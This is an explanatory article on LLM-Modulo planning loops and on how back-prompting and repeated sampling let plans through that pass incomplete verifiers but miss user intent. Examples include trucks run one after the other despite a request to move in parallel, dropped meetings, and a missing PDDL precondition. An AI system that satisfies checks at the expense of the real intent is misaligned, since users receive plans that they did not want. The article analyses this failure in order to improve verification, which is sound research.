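# How back-prompting loops exploit incomplete verifiers

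## The LLM-Modulo loop: a language model proposes, external critics check

In an LLM-Modulo system, a large language model (LLM) drafts a solution to a planning or similar task, other components check the draft, and any faults they find go back to the model as its next prompt. The cycle repeats until the draft passes or the system runs out of attempts. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general design, which is attractive because the checks can guarantee correctness and a language model alone cannot.

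A plan can pass every check in such a loop and still not be what the user wanted. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission, written in ordinary English, that tells two trucks to drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least 1 metre apart. Their direct routes cross, and if the trucks set off together at the same speed, they reach the crossing at the same moment. The software that computes their motion then fails and reports a collision to the language model. After such reports, the model rewrote the plan so that the second truck starts only after the first has finished. The software then found a feasible motion and the system accepted the plan, although the user had asked for the trucks to move in parallel.

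In this system the language model also writes the formal constraints, so a requirement it leaves out may go unchecked. The altered mission is a thought experiment and does not measure how often this happens. Dai and colleagues report an overall success rate of 87.9% with GPT-5 across seven settings of this kind.

The language model is the *proposer*. A *critic*, or verifier, is any component that accepts or rejects a candidate, with or without reasons. *Back-prompting* means sending those verdicts to the proposer as its next prompt. The *specification* is everything the critics jointly check, and the *intent* is what the user wants, written down or not. The one-after-the-other truck plan lies in the *gap* between the two because it satisfies the specification but violates the intent.

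### PDDL and VAL

The design comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains that a PDDL problem has two files. The domain file lists the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the action is possible) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A formal description of this kind is called a *domain model*.

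Blocks World is the standard toy example. Blocks sit on a table or on one another, and the goal is to stack some of them in a given order. One precondition of picking up a block is that nothing sits on top of it.

The program VAL checks a plan against a PDDL description. Such a checker starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions and applies its effects in order, then tests whether the goal holds. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes an executor that works this way after first checking syntax. If a plan picks up the red block while the blue one is still on top of it, the checker rejects the plan. VAL can also name the precondition that failed, which makes it useful for back-prompting.

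### One turn of the loop

In one travel query, a person wants to travel alone from Washington to Myrtle Beach from 13 to 15 March 2022 on a budget of $1,400. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues built the loop for queries like this one in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024). Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues later tried it on four scheduling tasks in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024).

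The loop starts with the user's statement of the problem. This statement is often incomplete, and in the general design the user fills in the missing parts with the language model's help. The travel queries already contain everything needed for a feasible plan, so the model skips this step and writes an itinerary with flights, meals, attractions and lodging.

Critics are often specialised programs that accept only their own notation, so Kambhampati and colleagues give each critic a reformulator, a module that translates the candidate into the required form. They use language models for this because the models are good at converting between formats. In the first travel system, a language model turns the free-form itinerary into JSON, a structured text format. A format critic then checks for broken syntax and missing entries before the other critics run, because they cannot process a malformed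 plan.

Then the remaining critics run. *Hard critics* test correctness, including whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it, whether the timeline is consistent, and whether the plan stays within its resources. VAL, a simulator or a set of unit tests can serve as a hard critic. *Soft critics* evaluate style, readability and fit with the user's preferences, and can be language models. The travel system treats the budget as a hard constraint and uses the benchmark's commonsense constraints, such as a variety of restaurants, as style critics.

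A meta controller combines the critiques into one prompt. It can pass them on in rotation, have a language model summarise them, or steer the proposer towards a different region of possible plans. The travel system joins all the critiques together. A critic may return only a rejection, one fault, a full list of faults, or a suggested repair. For the Myrtle Beach trip, the next prompt repeated the task and the rejected itinerary and listed two faults: the accommodation broke its minimum-nights rule, and the breakfast on day 3 was invalid or missing from the data.

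The loop stops when all the hard critics accept the candidate, which the system then returns, or when the budget of rounds runs out. A plan can therefore reach the user over a soft critic's objection, but never over a hard critic's. The travel and scheduling systems, which allow ten rounds, are stricter and require every critic to accept.

### Why external critics, and why no human in the inner loop

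A simpler design would have the language model check its own plans, but Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, points to experiments in which self-checking made results worse, with the model passing bad solutions and rejecting good ones. The usual argument for self-checking comes from complexity theory, which holds that solutions to many problems are easier to check than to find. Kambhampati replies that this is irrelevant if the model retrieves plausible text instead of solving problems, because retrieval need not get easier when the task does. The experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation, and the reliability of language-model critics is a separate question.

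The objections to human prompting are different. Reading and correcting repeated drafts takes more time than people have for complex problems. It also makes the results unreliable evidence of what the model can do, because a person who knows what a good plan looks like can steer the model without meaning to. The same thing happened with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioner. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore involve people only in setting up the task. An expert helps build the domain model once per domain, and a user helps complete the problem statement once per problem.

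This is sensible for measuring and for scaling, but nobody who knows the intent reads the model's drafts while the loop runs. Any part of the intent missing from both the problem statement and the critics therefore cannot guide the drafts.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that when a classical planner can solve a problem outright, it may do so at a tiny fraction of the LLM-Modulo loop's cost. They propose the loop for problems that no single planner's language can express, but for which a designer can still write separate checks and combine them. They compare this to NASA mission planning, in which each reviewer can at best certify "no objection" from their own point of view.

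### Sound and complete critics

The loop's guarantee of correctness depends on its critics being *sound*. A critic is sound for a property if it never accepts a candidate that violates the property, and complete if it never rejects a candidate that has it.

For the property "costs at most $1,400", a critic that adds up every price correctly and compares the total with $1,400 is both sound and complete. If it first rounds each price up to the next hundred, it remains sound, because the rounded total is never below the real one, but it will reject some trips that cost $1,390. If it instead uses exact prices but omits the hotel, it is complete, because it never rejects a trip within the limit, but it will accept a $1,600 trip if $500 of that is the hotel. A critic can have one of these properties and still be useless, since one that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything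 is complete.

Both words describe a critic relative to a particular property. The exact budget critic does not check whether the hotel is in the right city, but it is still sound for the budget.

Planning researchers also use "sound" and "complete" to describe whole planners, which can be confusing. A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. An LLM-Modulo system's soundness comes from its hard critics. Its completeness depends mostly on the language model, because the critics can accept a good plan only if the model proposes it.

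### The early results, and the same tests now

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known test of the loop, with GPT-4 as proposer and VAL as critic. They used Blocks World, a Logistics domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and Mystery Blocks World. Mystery Blocks World is Blocks World with misleading names ("pickup" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast"), a change that does not affect a classical planner.

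| Task | GPT-4, single attempt | Failed problems solved within 15 rounds | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 206 of 600 (34.3%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.68 |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 (14%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.31 |
| Mystery Blocks World | 26 of 600 (4.3%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

The 82%, 70% and 10% are shares of problems that GPT-4 had already got wrong, fifty per domain, although the 2024 position paper quotes them as the level that performance reaches with back-prompting. If the fifty in Blocks World were typical of all 394 failures, a single attempt followed by the loop would solve about 88% of the full set. The loop solved only 10% in Mystery, even though VAL was just as good a critic there, because GPT-4 rarely proposed a valid plan.

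Gains on the messier scheduling tasks varied. Gundawar and colleagues report that, with ten rounds, GPT-4o rose from 8.3% to 23.9% on travel queries and from 3.4% to 40% on trips through several cities. They took their critics from the benchmarks' own evaluation code, so these scores mostly measure how often a plan passed the checks and are unlikely to reveal anything the checks missed.

These findings about the proposer are out of date. The 2023 and 2024 papers argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, and in 2023 the best model solved about 12% of problems across these domains. Corrêa and colleagues have since tested newer models, without tools, on 360 new problems from eight domains and checked every plan with VAL. These problems are far harder, with up to 477 blocks where the usual benchmark has five. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved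 none. The strongest classical planner in the comparison solved 234.

Replacing every name with a random string still lowers scores, though much less than it used to. With the names replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems and GPT-5 solved 152. Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often recognized the familiar puzzle despite the random strings, so memory may account for some of its score. But on the four domains it never identified, its total fell by only seven problems.

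La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested newer models on PlanBench, the benchmark that grew out of the early tests. On its own, Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.8% on Logistics and 97.0% on Mystery Blocks World, while GPT-5.4 scored 49.3% and 33.3%. A language model graded the plans, with 50 problems per run, so these scores are less reliable than those from VAL. Even so, 97% on Mystery Blocks World is a large change from the early test, where back-prompting led to correct plans for only five of fifty problems.

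The external checker is still needed. Corrêa and colleagues discard every plan that fails VAL, because a language model that usually plans well can still get a particular plan wrong. In 2023 it was hard to get any plan past the critics. When a model's plans pass most of the time, their value depends much more on what the critics check.

### Goodhart's law and its two routes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people start optimising for it. In an LLM-Modulo loop, the measure is the critics' approval, which stands in for whether the plan meets the intent. Approval can be decent evidence of a good plan when the planner was simply trying to plan well. The loop can weaken that evidence in two ways.

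One is selection. The system draws proposals and keeps the first that passes, and the proposer need not learn anything along the way. Meeting Planning, one of the four scheduling tasks, shows how this could go wrong. The user wants to meet as many friends as possible in a day. Apart from the format check, the only critic in Gundawar and colleagues' system tests whether each planned meeting fits the friend's availability and the traveller's location. An itinerary with ten meetings has many chances to fail that test, and one with two meetings has few. Other things equal, keeping the first conflict-free itinerary favours the short ones, which is the opposite of what the user asked for. (This follows from how the critic works; the published accuracy figures do not isolate the effect.)

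The loop can also exploit an incomplete verifier through feedback. When a critic reports a fault, the proposer changes the plan to remove it. The critique doesn't cover properties that no critic checks, so the repair may well come at their expense. In the truck mission without its time limit, selection alone would produce a plan that moves the trucks one at a time only if the model happened to propose one. A collision report makes that plan an obvious next try, since trucks that never move at the same time cannot meet at the crossing.

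## What the correctness guarantee covers, and what hard critics leave unchecked

Selection and feedback can lead the loop to a bad plan only if the critics would accept that plan. Whether they would depends on the critics and their data, not on how good the language model is.

*C* is the set of outputs that all the critics accept, and *I* is the set of outputs that fit the user's intent. The gap is *C* minus *I*, the outputs that the critics accept but the user does not want. If the gap is empty, the user can rely on anything the loop returns. Otherwise a bad plan can get through, and how often that happens depends on what the proposer tends to write. The critics also reject the good plans in *I* minus *C*, which leaves the user with fewer answers but does not let wrong ones through.

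### Four links from approval to intent

The gap is empty if four conditions hold:

1. Every critic is sound for its own property.
2. The properties together imply the written requirements, meaning everything the problem statement asks for. (The specification, which is what the critics jointly check, may cover less.)
3. The domain model, or whatever data the critics use instead, matches the world.
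4. The written requirements match the intent.

Suppose there are *k* critics, and let *P*₁ to *P*ₖ be the sets of outputs that have each critic's property. Let *M* be the outputs that meet the written requirements according to the domain model, and *W* the outputs that meet them in reality. The four conditions then form a chain:

*C* ⊆ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₖ ⊆ *M* ⊆ *W* ⊆ *I*

Here ∩ means the outputs that belong to every set it joins. Each ⊆ is one link, and means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right.

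Sound critics secure only the first of the four links, because an output in *C* has passed every critic, and a sound critic passes only outputs that have its property. A budget critic with perfect arithmetic will accept a trip to the wrong city, which breaks the second link if no other critic checks the destination. It will accept a hotel that has raised its prices since someone compiled the data, which breaks the third link. It will also accept a twelve-hour night coach journey for a traveller who stated her budget but not her bad back, which breaks the fourth.

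The chain is sufficient for correctness but not necessary. If nothing checks that the hotel is in the right city, but the data happens to list only hotels in that city, the missing check does no harm. Correctness on that point then depends on the data, and anyone who guarantees it has to know beforehand that the data is limited in this way.

Errors in a domain model also differ in their consequences. A model that allows 40 minutes for a 20-minute transfer will reject some good plans, but every plan it approves still works. One that allows 10 minutes will approve plans in which the traveller misses her train.

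### "No objection" and "guaranteed correct"

Kambhampati and colleagues draw a comparison with NASA, whose "no objection" certificates fit the first link well. A certificate from reviewer *i* means that the plan is in *P*ᵢ but doesn't cover the rest of the chain. They are similarly careful about their tests with VAL, calling an accepted plan "guaranteed correct by its model".

Gundawar and colleagues make a stronger claim in their study of four scheduling tasks. They describe the framework as a language model with a "complete set of sound verifiers" and conclude that the system can never produce a fallacious output. "Complete" here describes the whole set of critics, which is different from the completeness of a single critic. A clearer term is a *sufficient* set of critics, meaning that any output they all approve satisfies the intent.

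If the set is sufficient, the gap is empty, so the claim is true as a conditional. But Gundawar and colleagues take their critics from the benchmarks and do not argue that these are sufficient. Later in the same paper, they state a weaker guarantee, that every returned solution passes the critics. In their earlier travel study, they likewise guarantee soundness "consistent with the critics used". These weaker versions need only the first of the four links that the stronger claim requires.

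### Testing the claim on four scheduling tasks

The four tasks are Travel Planner, which contains the travel queries described earlier, and three from a benchmark that Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *NATURAL PLAN*, built to test planning in ordinary English. In Trip Planning the user wants to visit several European cities by direct flights. In Meeting Planning a visitor to San Francisco wants to see as many friends as possible in a day, and in Calendar Scheduling a group needs a time to meet. Gundawar and colleagues compared a single attempt with up to ten rounds of the loop:

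| Task | Problems | What the critics test, besides format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 180 | The benchmark's hard and commonsense constraints | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip Planning | 1,600 | Length of each stay, available flights, presence at dated events | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting Planning | 1,000 | Whether each planned meeting is feasible | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
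| Calendar Scheduling | 1,000 | Clashes with the attendees' calendars | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

These figures are out of date as a measure of language models. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash saturate the *NATURAL PLAN* tasks on their own. The critics are still worth examining, because a better proposer does not change what they test.

#### Trip Planning

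The strong claim is best supported here. Zheng and colleagues added constraints to each problem until only one itinerary satisfied them all. If the three critics check all of these constraints, as they appear to, *C* contains only the itinerary the user asked for.

In a less tidy example from Gundawar and colleagues, the user wants to see ten cities in 25 days, and GPT-4o-mini's plan runs to day 32. The critic rejects the plan for lasting 41 days instead of the expected 34. Both numbers count each of the nine travel days twice, once for the departure city and once for the arrival city. The rejection is therefore correct, but the proposer now has to reconcile a 34-day target with a 25-day request.

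The complaint also leaves out the plan's flight from Dubrovnik to Stuttgart, which is not on the list of direct flights. Perhaps the code stops at the first fault it finds. The plan failed anyway, but anyone relying on the flight critic would want to test it separately.

#### Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning

The second link is doubtful in both of these tasks. Zheng and colleagues gave some calendar problems an extra condition, such as meeting at the earliest time when everyone is free. As Gundawar and colleagues describe it, the critic looks only for clashes. In one problem from their prompt, Roger, Karen and Dorothy need half an hour on Monday at their earliest availability, and the right answer is 11:00. All three are also free from 13:00 to 14:00, so a critic that looks only for clashes would also accept a meeting at 13:30.

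The Meeting Planning critic checks only whether a schedule is feasible, not how many friends the traveller meets. In the published example, the traveller hopes to see four people. Her draft schedule has her reach Golden Gate Park at 9:25 and meet Ashley immediately, but Ashley doesn't arrive until 9:30. The critic reports an invalid time or location for that step.

Waiting five minutes would repair the schedule, but so would dropping the meeting with Ashley. The other three meetings are feasible, so the shorter schedule also passes, even though the user could have met all four people. This critic would also pass a schedule with no meetings, because it contains no step to reject, and only the format critic could stop it.

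The accuracy figures do not show how often this happened, because it is unclear what they count. In the original benchmark, Zheng and colleagues extract the times and places from a plan and require all of them to match a reference plan. Under that rule, a schedule without Ashley would be scored as wrong. If the accuracy figures use the same rule, every critic could have approved the schedules for some of the 40.2% of Meeting Planning problems that GPT-4o failed, and each of those schedules would be a counterexample to the guarantee.

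If Gundawar and colleagues instead counted a plan as correct whenever the critic approved it, then 59.8% is the share of problems with a feasible schedule, regardless of how many friends the traveller met. They do not state how they score a missed friend. They changed the scoring for the calendar task after finding that some problems had several valid answers where the benchmark expected one, but they do not say whether a later slot counts as valid when the user asked for the earliest.

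A better critic for this task is possible. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes Mind Evolution, a system that keeps a population of draft plans and has a language model combine and revise the better ones. Its evaluator for Meeting Planning deducts points for every friend left out, as well as for clashes and for meeting the same person twice. The feedback lists the missing friends and includes a question about whether the plan could fit more of them in.

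Even so, Lee and colleagues could not tell when a search had found the best schedule, because in some problems no schedule includes everyone, so they let every search run to its limit. A critic can check whether a meeting is feasible by looking only at the current schedule, but to confirm that five meetings are the most possible, it would have to rule out every schedule with six.

For the largest problems, with ten friends, a program could try all 3,628,800 orders in which to visit them. That program would be a sufficient critic, but it would also find the best schedule by itself, so the language model would not need to propose one.

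#### Travel Planner

In Travel Planner, the critics and the judge are the same code, so all 43 itineraries that produced GPT-4o's 23.9% score would count as correct even if that code contained a mistake.

A false acceptance shows up only when the judge checks something the critics don't. The earlier travel study includes such a case, because Gundawar and colleagues also ran the loop with some of the critics switched off. With only the commonsense critics on, 16.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's final plans (30 of 180) satisfied all the commonsense constraints, but only 2.8% (5 of 180) satisfied all the benchmark's constraints. So 25 of the 30 plans that these critics would approve broke a hard constraint, such as the budget.

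With only the hard critics in place, about 10 plans satisfied all the hard constraints and about 3 satisfied everything.

The proportions will not hold for a modern system, because nobody would leave out the budget critic on purpose and GPT-3.5 Turbo was a weak proposer even then. But the way the failures were found is still relevant, because all 25 plans would have counted as successes if the judge had used only the commonsense constraints.

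### What the travel benchmark itself leaves out

Even with all its critics switched on, Travel Planner represents travel only roughly. Gundawar and colleagues describe the $1,400 budget for the Myrtle Beach trip as covering all travel expenses. Yet their instructions for writing a budget critic list only transport, meals and accommodation, and the table of attractions contains names, addresses and phone numbers but no prices. The total therefore leaves out admission fees, including the fee for the SkyWheel, a large Ferris wheel in the first draft of that trip.

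The accommodation data is stranger, with New York rooms listed under other cities. For Myrtle Beach, the same draft chose a "Cozy Brooklyn Room" next to the Pratt Institute, which is in New York, some 900 kilometres away. The critic flagged the room only because of its minimum-nights rule. A sample itinerary in the prompt, which shows the model what a good answer looks like, has a party of seven visit Charlotte and sleep in Bushwick, another part of Brooklyn. These errors don't matter in a simulated benchmark, where plans are checked only against the supplied data and nobody travels, but they would matter a good deal to a real customer of a system with the same critics.

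The benchmark also contains rules that no user wrote down. Lee and colleagues mention two: the trip must return to its starting city, and the traveller may not visit the same restaurant twice. These are the benchmark designers' guesses about what people want. The first is usually right, but the second rule rejects a good plan for anyone who wants to return to a restaurant she likes. That plan belongs to *I* minus *C*.

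*TripCraft* (2025), a benchmark for detailed itineraries, gives examples of plans that older pass-or-fail checks rate equally although they differ in timing, distance, the order of visits and how well they suit the traveller. It replaces the single verdict with continuous scores for these qualities. The language-model itineraries in its tests include sightseeing that continues after the traveller's departure time and hotels far from any public transport.

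*RETAIL* (2025) tests itineraries against ten commonsense measures and four measures of user preference. Most of what it adds to earlier benchmarks concerns consistency in space and time and compliance with preferences. A survey, *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), reports a similar complaint that earlier benchmarks paid too little attention to whether a route makes geographical sense, whether the stops are attractive and whether the timing can adapt. The survey also covers ChinaTravel, a benchmark in which people described their wishes in a questionnaire, often in ambiguous or undefined terms. A program can't test for "a relaxed pace" until someone defines it, for example as a maximum number of museums per day.

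*TripCraft* does not show with its seven-day plans how many itineraries pass every older check and then fail on timing or distance, because none of those plans passed all the ordinary constraints. Its comparisons show that the older checks do not distinguish some better plans from worse ones, but they do not measure how often a loop using those checks would return a worse one.

### A missing precondition in PDDL

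For the third link, Blocks World provides a small example that a reader can check by hand. In the usual domain file, the action of picking up a block from the table looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (hand-empty))))
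```

The robot arm may pick up a block if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty. Suppose the person writing the file forgets only `(clear ?x)` in the precondition.

Now take three blocks. The blue one sits on the red one, the red and green ones stand on the table, and the goal is to have red on green. The proposer offers a plan with two steps, and VAL works through it:

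| Step | What VAL tests | What the model then records |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up red | Red is on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds red; blue is still on red |
| Stack red on green | The hand holds red; nothing is on green | Red is on green; the hand is empty |

VAL accepts the plan because each action's preconditions, as written in the file, hold when the action is applied, and the goal holds at the end. But a real arm that reaches down for the red block hits the blue one, so the plan fails at its first step.

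VAL's verdict is sound for the property "valid according to this file", but the file is wrong. The model ends in an impossible state, because stacking a block marks that block's top as clear while the blue block is still recorded as sitting on it. VAL does not detect this because it tests only preconditions and goals.

The correct plan has four steps: lift blue off red, put it on the table, pick up red, and stack it on green. VAL accepts this plan too. Deleting a precondition removes a test without changing any effects, so every plan that was valid before is still valid, and *C* can grow but not shrink. An engineer who tests the domain file only with valid plans will therefore never discover the omission, so she also has to test plans that should fail.

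Anyone who knows the textbook version can easily spot a slip like this one, but other omissions can't be found by checking against a textbook. The standard Blocks World file, for example, does not mention weight. If the arm can lift two kilograms and the red block weighs three, VAL will approve plans that the arm cannot carry out. The early tests of back-prompting with VAL could not run into this problem because their blocks existed only in the PDDL files, so the files could not leave out anything about them.

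### Domain models and critics that language models write

Writing a domain model by hand takes an expert a long time. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model suggest the actions, preconditions and effects, and that a human expert correct and approve them. VAL can then use the resulting domain model for every problem in the domain. They acknowledge that knowledge from a language model is easy to obtain only if it doesn't have to be correct, and the expert's review is supposed to make it correct.

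Missing preconditions are harder for the expert to catch than wrong ones, because a wrong one is on the page while she has to think of a missing one herself. She reviews each domain only once, so an oversight affects every later plan.

In their travel system, Kambhampati and colleagues had the language model list the kinds of critic that a travel plan needs, with light human supervision. If the list omits a kind of critic, no later step raises an error. The same model may then write the plans, and it could easily overlook the same consideration again. Nobody in these studies measured how often this happens.

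Language models can also write the critics' code. Gundawar and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo each critic's purpose, the available data tables and functions, and the itinerary format. It wrote eight critics for the travel task, including ones for budget, room type, cuisine and restaurant variety. After small repairs to syntax and function calls, the critics worked as well as the benchmark's own. Gundawar and colleagues suggest that compilers and parsers could automate those repairs.

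This is an encouraging result about code generation, but it depends on having the benchmark's critics for comparison. A team building a loop for a new domain has no such reference. Compilers also don't catch the errors that matter most for the guarantee. Suppose a budget critic doesn't multiply the price of a meal by the number of travellers. The code still runs, but it records a $140 dinner for seven people as $20.

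The instructions to GPT-4-Turbo rule out this mistake because they tell the model to account for the number of people and list the costs to include. Whoever wrote them had already worked out what a budget check must cover. The experiment therefore mostly shows that a language model can turn a good description of a critic into working code. It doesn't show whether the model would have come up with that description by itself.

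### Errors in translation

A critic that needs formal input checks a translation of the proposer's plan, not the plan itself. If *t*(*x*) is the translation of plan *x*, a sound critic guarantees that any *t*(*x*) it accepts has the required property, but the user receives *x*. When the translator is unreliable, *x* may lack the property even though *t*(*x*) has it, so the translator and the sound program together form an unsound critic.

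Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that syntax critics check the translation in a small loop of their own. That will catch a missing bracket or an empty field, but not a translation that is well formed and wrong. If the draft itinerary has the traveller spend the second night in a $300 hotel, and the translator copies the first night's $90 hostel into both days, the result is valid JSON and the budget critic will add it up correctly.

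Translation also drops any information that the target format has no field for. The Travel Planner format in the four-task study has fields for the day, the number of people, the city, transport, three meals, attractions and accommodation. It records when a flight leaves, but not when a visit starts or ends. A draft could send the traveller to a museum an hour after it closes, but the translated plan would list only the museum, so no later critic could detect the error. The timing faults in *TripCraft* are of this kind, and catching them requires a more detailed format as well as more critics.

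Requests also have to be translated into constraints the software can check. The truck mission described earlier went wrong because the software's constraints left out "in parallel", so a plan that did not meet that requirement could pass. In Travel Planner's test set, the user's constraints likewise appear only in ordinary English, and Lee and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to extract them. They asked the model each question, such as whether the traveller had requested particular cuisines, several times and took the majority answer.

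They then checked the method on the validation set, where the benchmark provides the constraints in structured form, and the extracted constraints all matched those provided. For the test set, they submitted their finished plans to the benchmark's server, and its verdicts matched theirs.

This is good evidence that the translation worked for these queries, which mention a small range of constraints in fairly regular wording. It also required an answer key both times. Majority voting removes the model's occasional mistakes, but if the model misreads a phrase the same way every time, all the votes will agree on the wrong translation.

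## Repeated sampling: how selection alone lets wrong answers through

A wrong plan that the verifier would accept can reach the user only if the proposer writes it. That may be unlikely on any one attempt, but a loop makes many attempts and keeps the first plan that passes. The early LLM-Modulo systems allowed ten or fifteen rounds, and researchers who study repeated sampling sometimes draw ten thousand answers to a single problem.

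The simplest loop of this kind gives the proposer no feedback. When the critics reject a draft, the proposer starts again from the same prompt, so nothing steers it towards errors the critics miss. Wrong answers still get through, and a short calculation gives the rate.

### The precision ceiling

Three probabilities describe this loop on a given task. *p* is the chance that a proposal is correct, *t* is the chance that the critics accept a correct proposal, and *f* is the false acceptance rate, the chance that they accept a wrong one. On each try, the critics accept a correct proposal with probability *tp* and a wrong one with probability *f*(1 − *p*). The chance that a try ends in acceptance is therefore

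*s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

*f* is the chance that one of the proposer's wrong plans passes the critics, so it depends on the proposer as well as on the critics. It can lie between 0 and 1 even when the critics are deterministic. VAL, for example, always gives the same verdict on the same plan, but the proposer writes a different plan each time, and some wrong plans can pass while others fail.

The loop returns a correct answer on try *k* if the critics reject the *k* − 1 proposals before it, which has probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹, and then accept a correct one. Adding these chances up over *N* tries gives a geometric series, with the sum

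P(correct answer within *N* tries) = (*tp*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The factor 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ is the chance that the critics accept any answer within *N* tries, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The factor *tp*/*s* is the precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision does not depend on *N*, so extra tries cannot improve it, and it caps the loop's success rate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a system that draws all *N* proposals first and then picks at random among the accepted ones.

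Suppose the critics accept every correct proposal (*t* = 1) and 2% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.02):

| Chance that a proposal is correct | Tries | Loop returns a correct answer | Loop returns a wrong answer | Loop returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.05 | 1 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 93.1% |
| | 10 | 37.0% | 14.1% | 48.9% |
| | 100 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 0.1% |
| *p* = 0.005 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 97.5% |
| | 10 | 4.5% | 17.8% | 77.7% |
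| | 100 | 18.5% | 73.5% | 8.0% |

With critics that reject 98% of wrong plans, the ceiling is about 72% when *p* is 0.05 and about 20% when *p* is 0.005. At *p* = 0.005, the proposer writes 199 wrong plans for every correct one, and the critics let through 2% of the wrong ones, so the loop accepts about four wrong plans for each correct one. To raise the ceiling to 95% on such a task, the critics would have to accept only about one in 3,800 wrong plans.

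With few tries, the user gets almost as many correct answers with the flawed critic as with a perfect one. At *p* = 0.05, the user gets a correct answer within ten tries 40% of the time with a perfect critic and 37% of the time with the flawed one. After a hundred tries, the figures are 99% and 72%. Iyengar proves that this gap is never more than *N* × *f*. But even at ten tries, the user gets a wrong answer 14% of the time with the flawed critic, compared with never for the perfect one.

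Rejecting correct plans also lowers precision, unless *f* is zero. If the critics in the example accepted only half of the correct plans, the ceiling at *p* = 0.05 would fall from 72% to 57%, because each wrongly rejected plan gives the proposer another chance to produce a wrong one that passes.

A verifier that rejects correct answers can also lower the success rate directly. Iyengar describes an agent that tried to fix real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified collection. With a single attempt at each, it fixed 32.5%. When a language-model critic had to approve each repair, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the critic rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt.

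### Easy tasks leave the loop early

On any single task, precision is the same in round 10 as in round 1, because each sample is drawn independently of the earlier ones. But a system usually works on many tasks, and the easy ones soon leave the loop.

Take 1,000 tasks, half of them easy (*p* = 0.5) and half hard (*p* = 0.005), with the same critics as before:

| Round | Easy tasks still in the loop | Hard tasks still in the loop | Answers accepted | Of these, correct | Precision |
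|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 267.5 | 252.5 | 94% |
| 2 | 245 | 488 | 137.1 | 124.9 | 91% |
| 3 | 120 | 475 | 73.1 | 62.4 | 85% |
| 5 | 29 | 452 | 26.0 | 16.7 | 64% |
| 10 | 1 | 398 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 23% |

(The entries are averages, so some are fractions.) An accepted answer in round 1 is probably the solution to an easy task. By round 10 almost every remaining task is hard, so precision has fallen close to 20%, the precision on hard tasks alone.

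After ten rounds the critics have accepted 611 answers, and 512 of them are correct, so overall precision is still 84% despite this decline. Of the 99 wrong answers, 89 are to hard tasks, where the user is also least likely to spot the mistake unaided. An operator who counted accepted answers would report 611 tasks solved. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a study of how to divide attempts among tasks, avoids this error by counting a task as solved only if the accepted answer is actually correct, and it records wrong acceptances separately. It also finds that tasks with lower pass rates produce longer outputs, so the late rounds use more tokens per attempt and yield fewer correct answers.

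Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the same decline on mathematics problems. They had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program accepted any solution whose final answer matched the answer key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematics PhDs graded 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from. They judged 28% of the solutions wrong in the group that needed two attempts, 35% in the group that needed three or four, and 49% in the group that needed five to eight.

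These rates are surprisingly high for a check against an answer key, probably because the human graders also failed solutions that reached the right number by unsound reasoning, as the study instructed its language-model graders to do. Each solution had only one human grader, and 100 solutions per group is a small sample, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Rao and colleagues prove a more general version of the result in the table. They assume that *f* is the same for every task and that, before any attempts, every value of *p* is equally likely. If only one of *N* attempts at a task is accepted, the expected chance that the accepted answer is wrong rises with *N*. Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard for this model, and an accepted answer to a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

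### What the formula assumes

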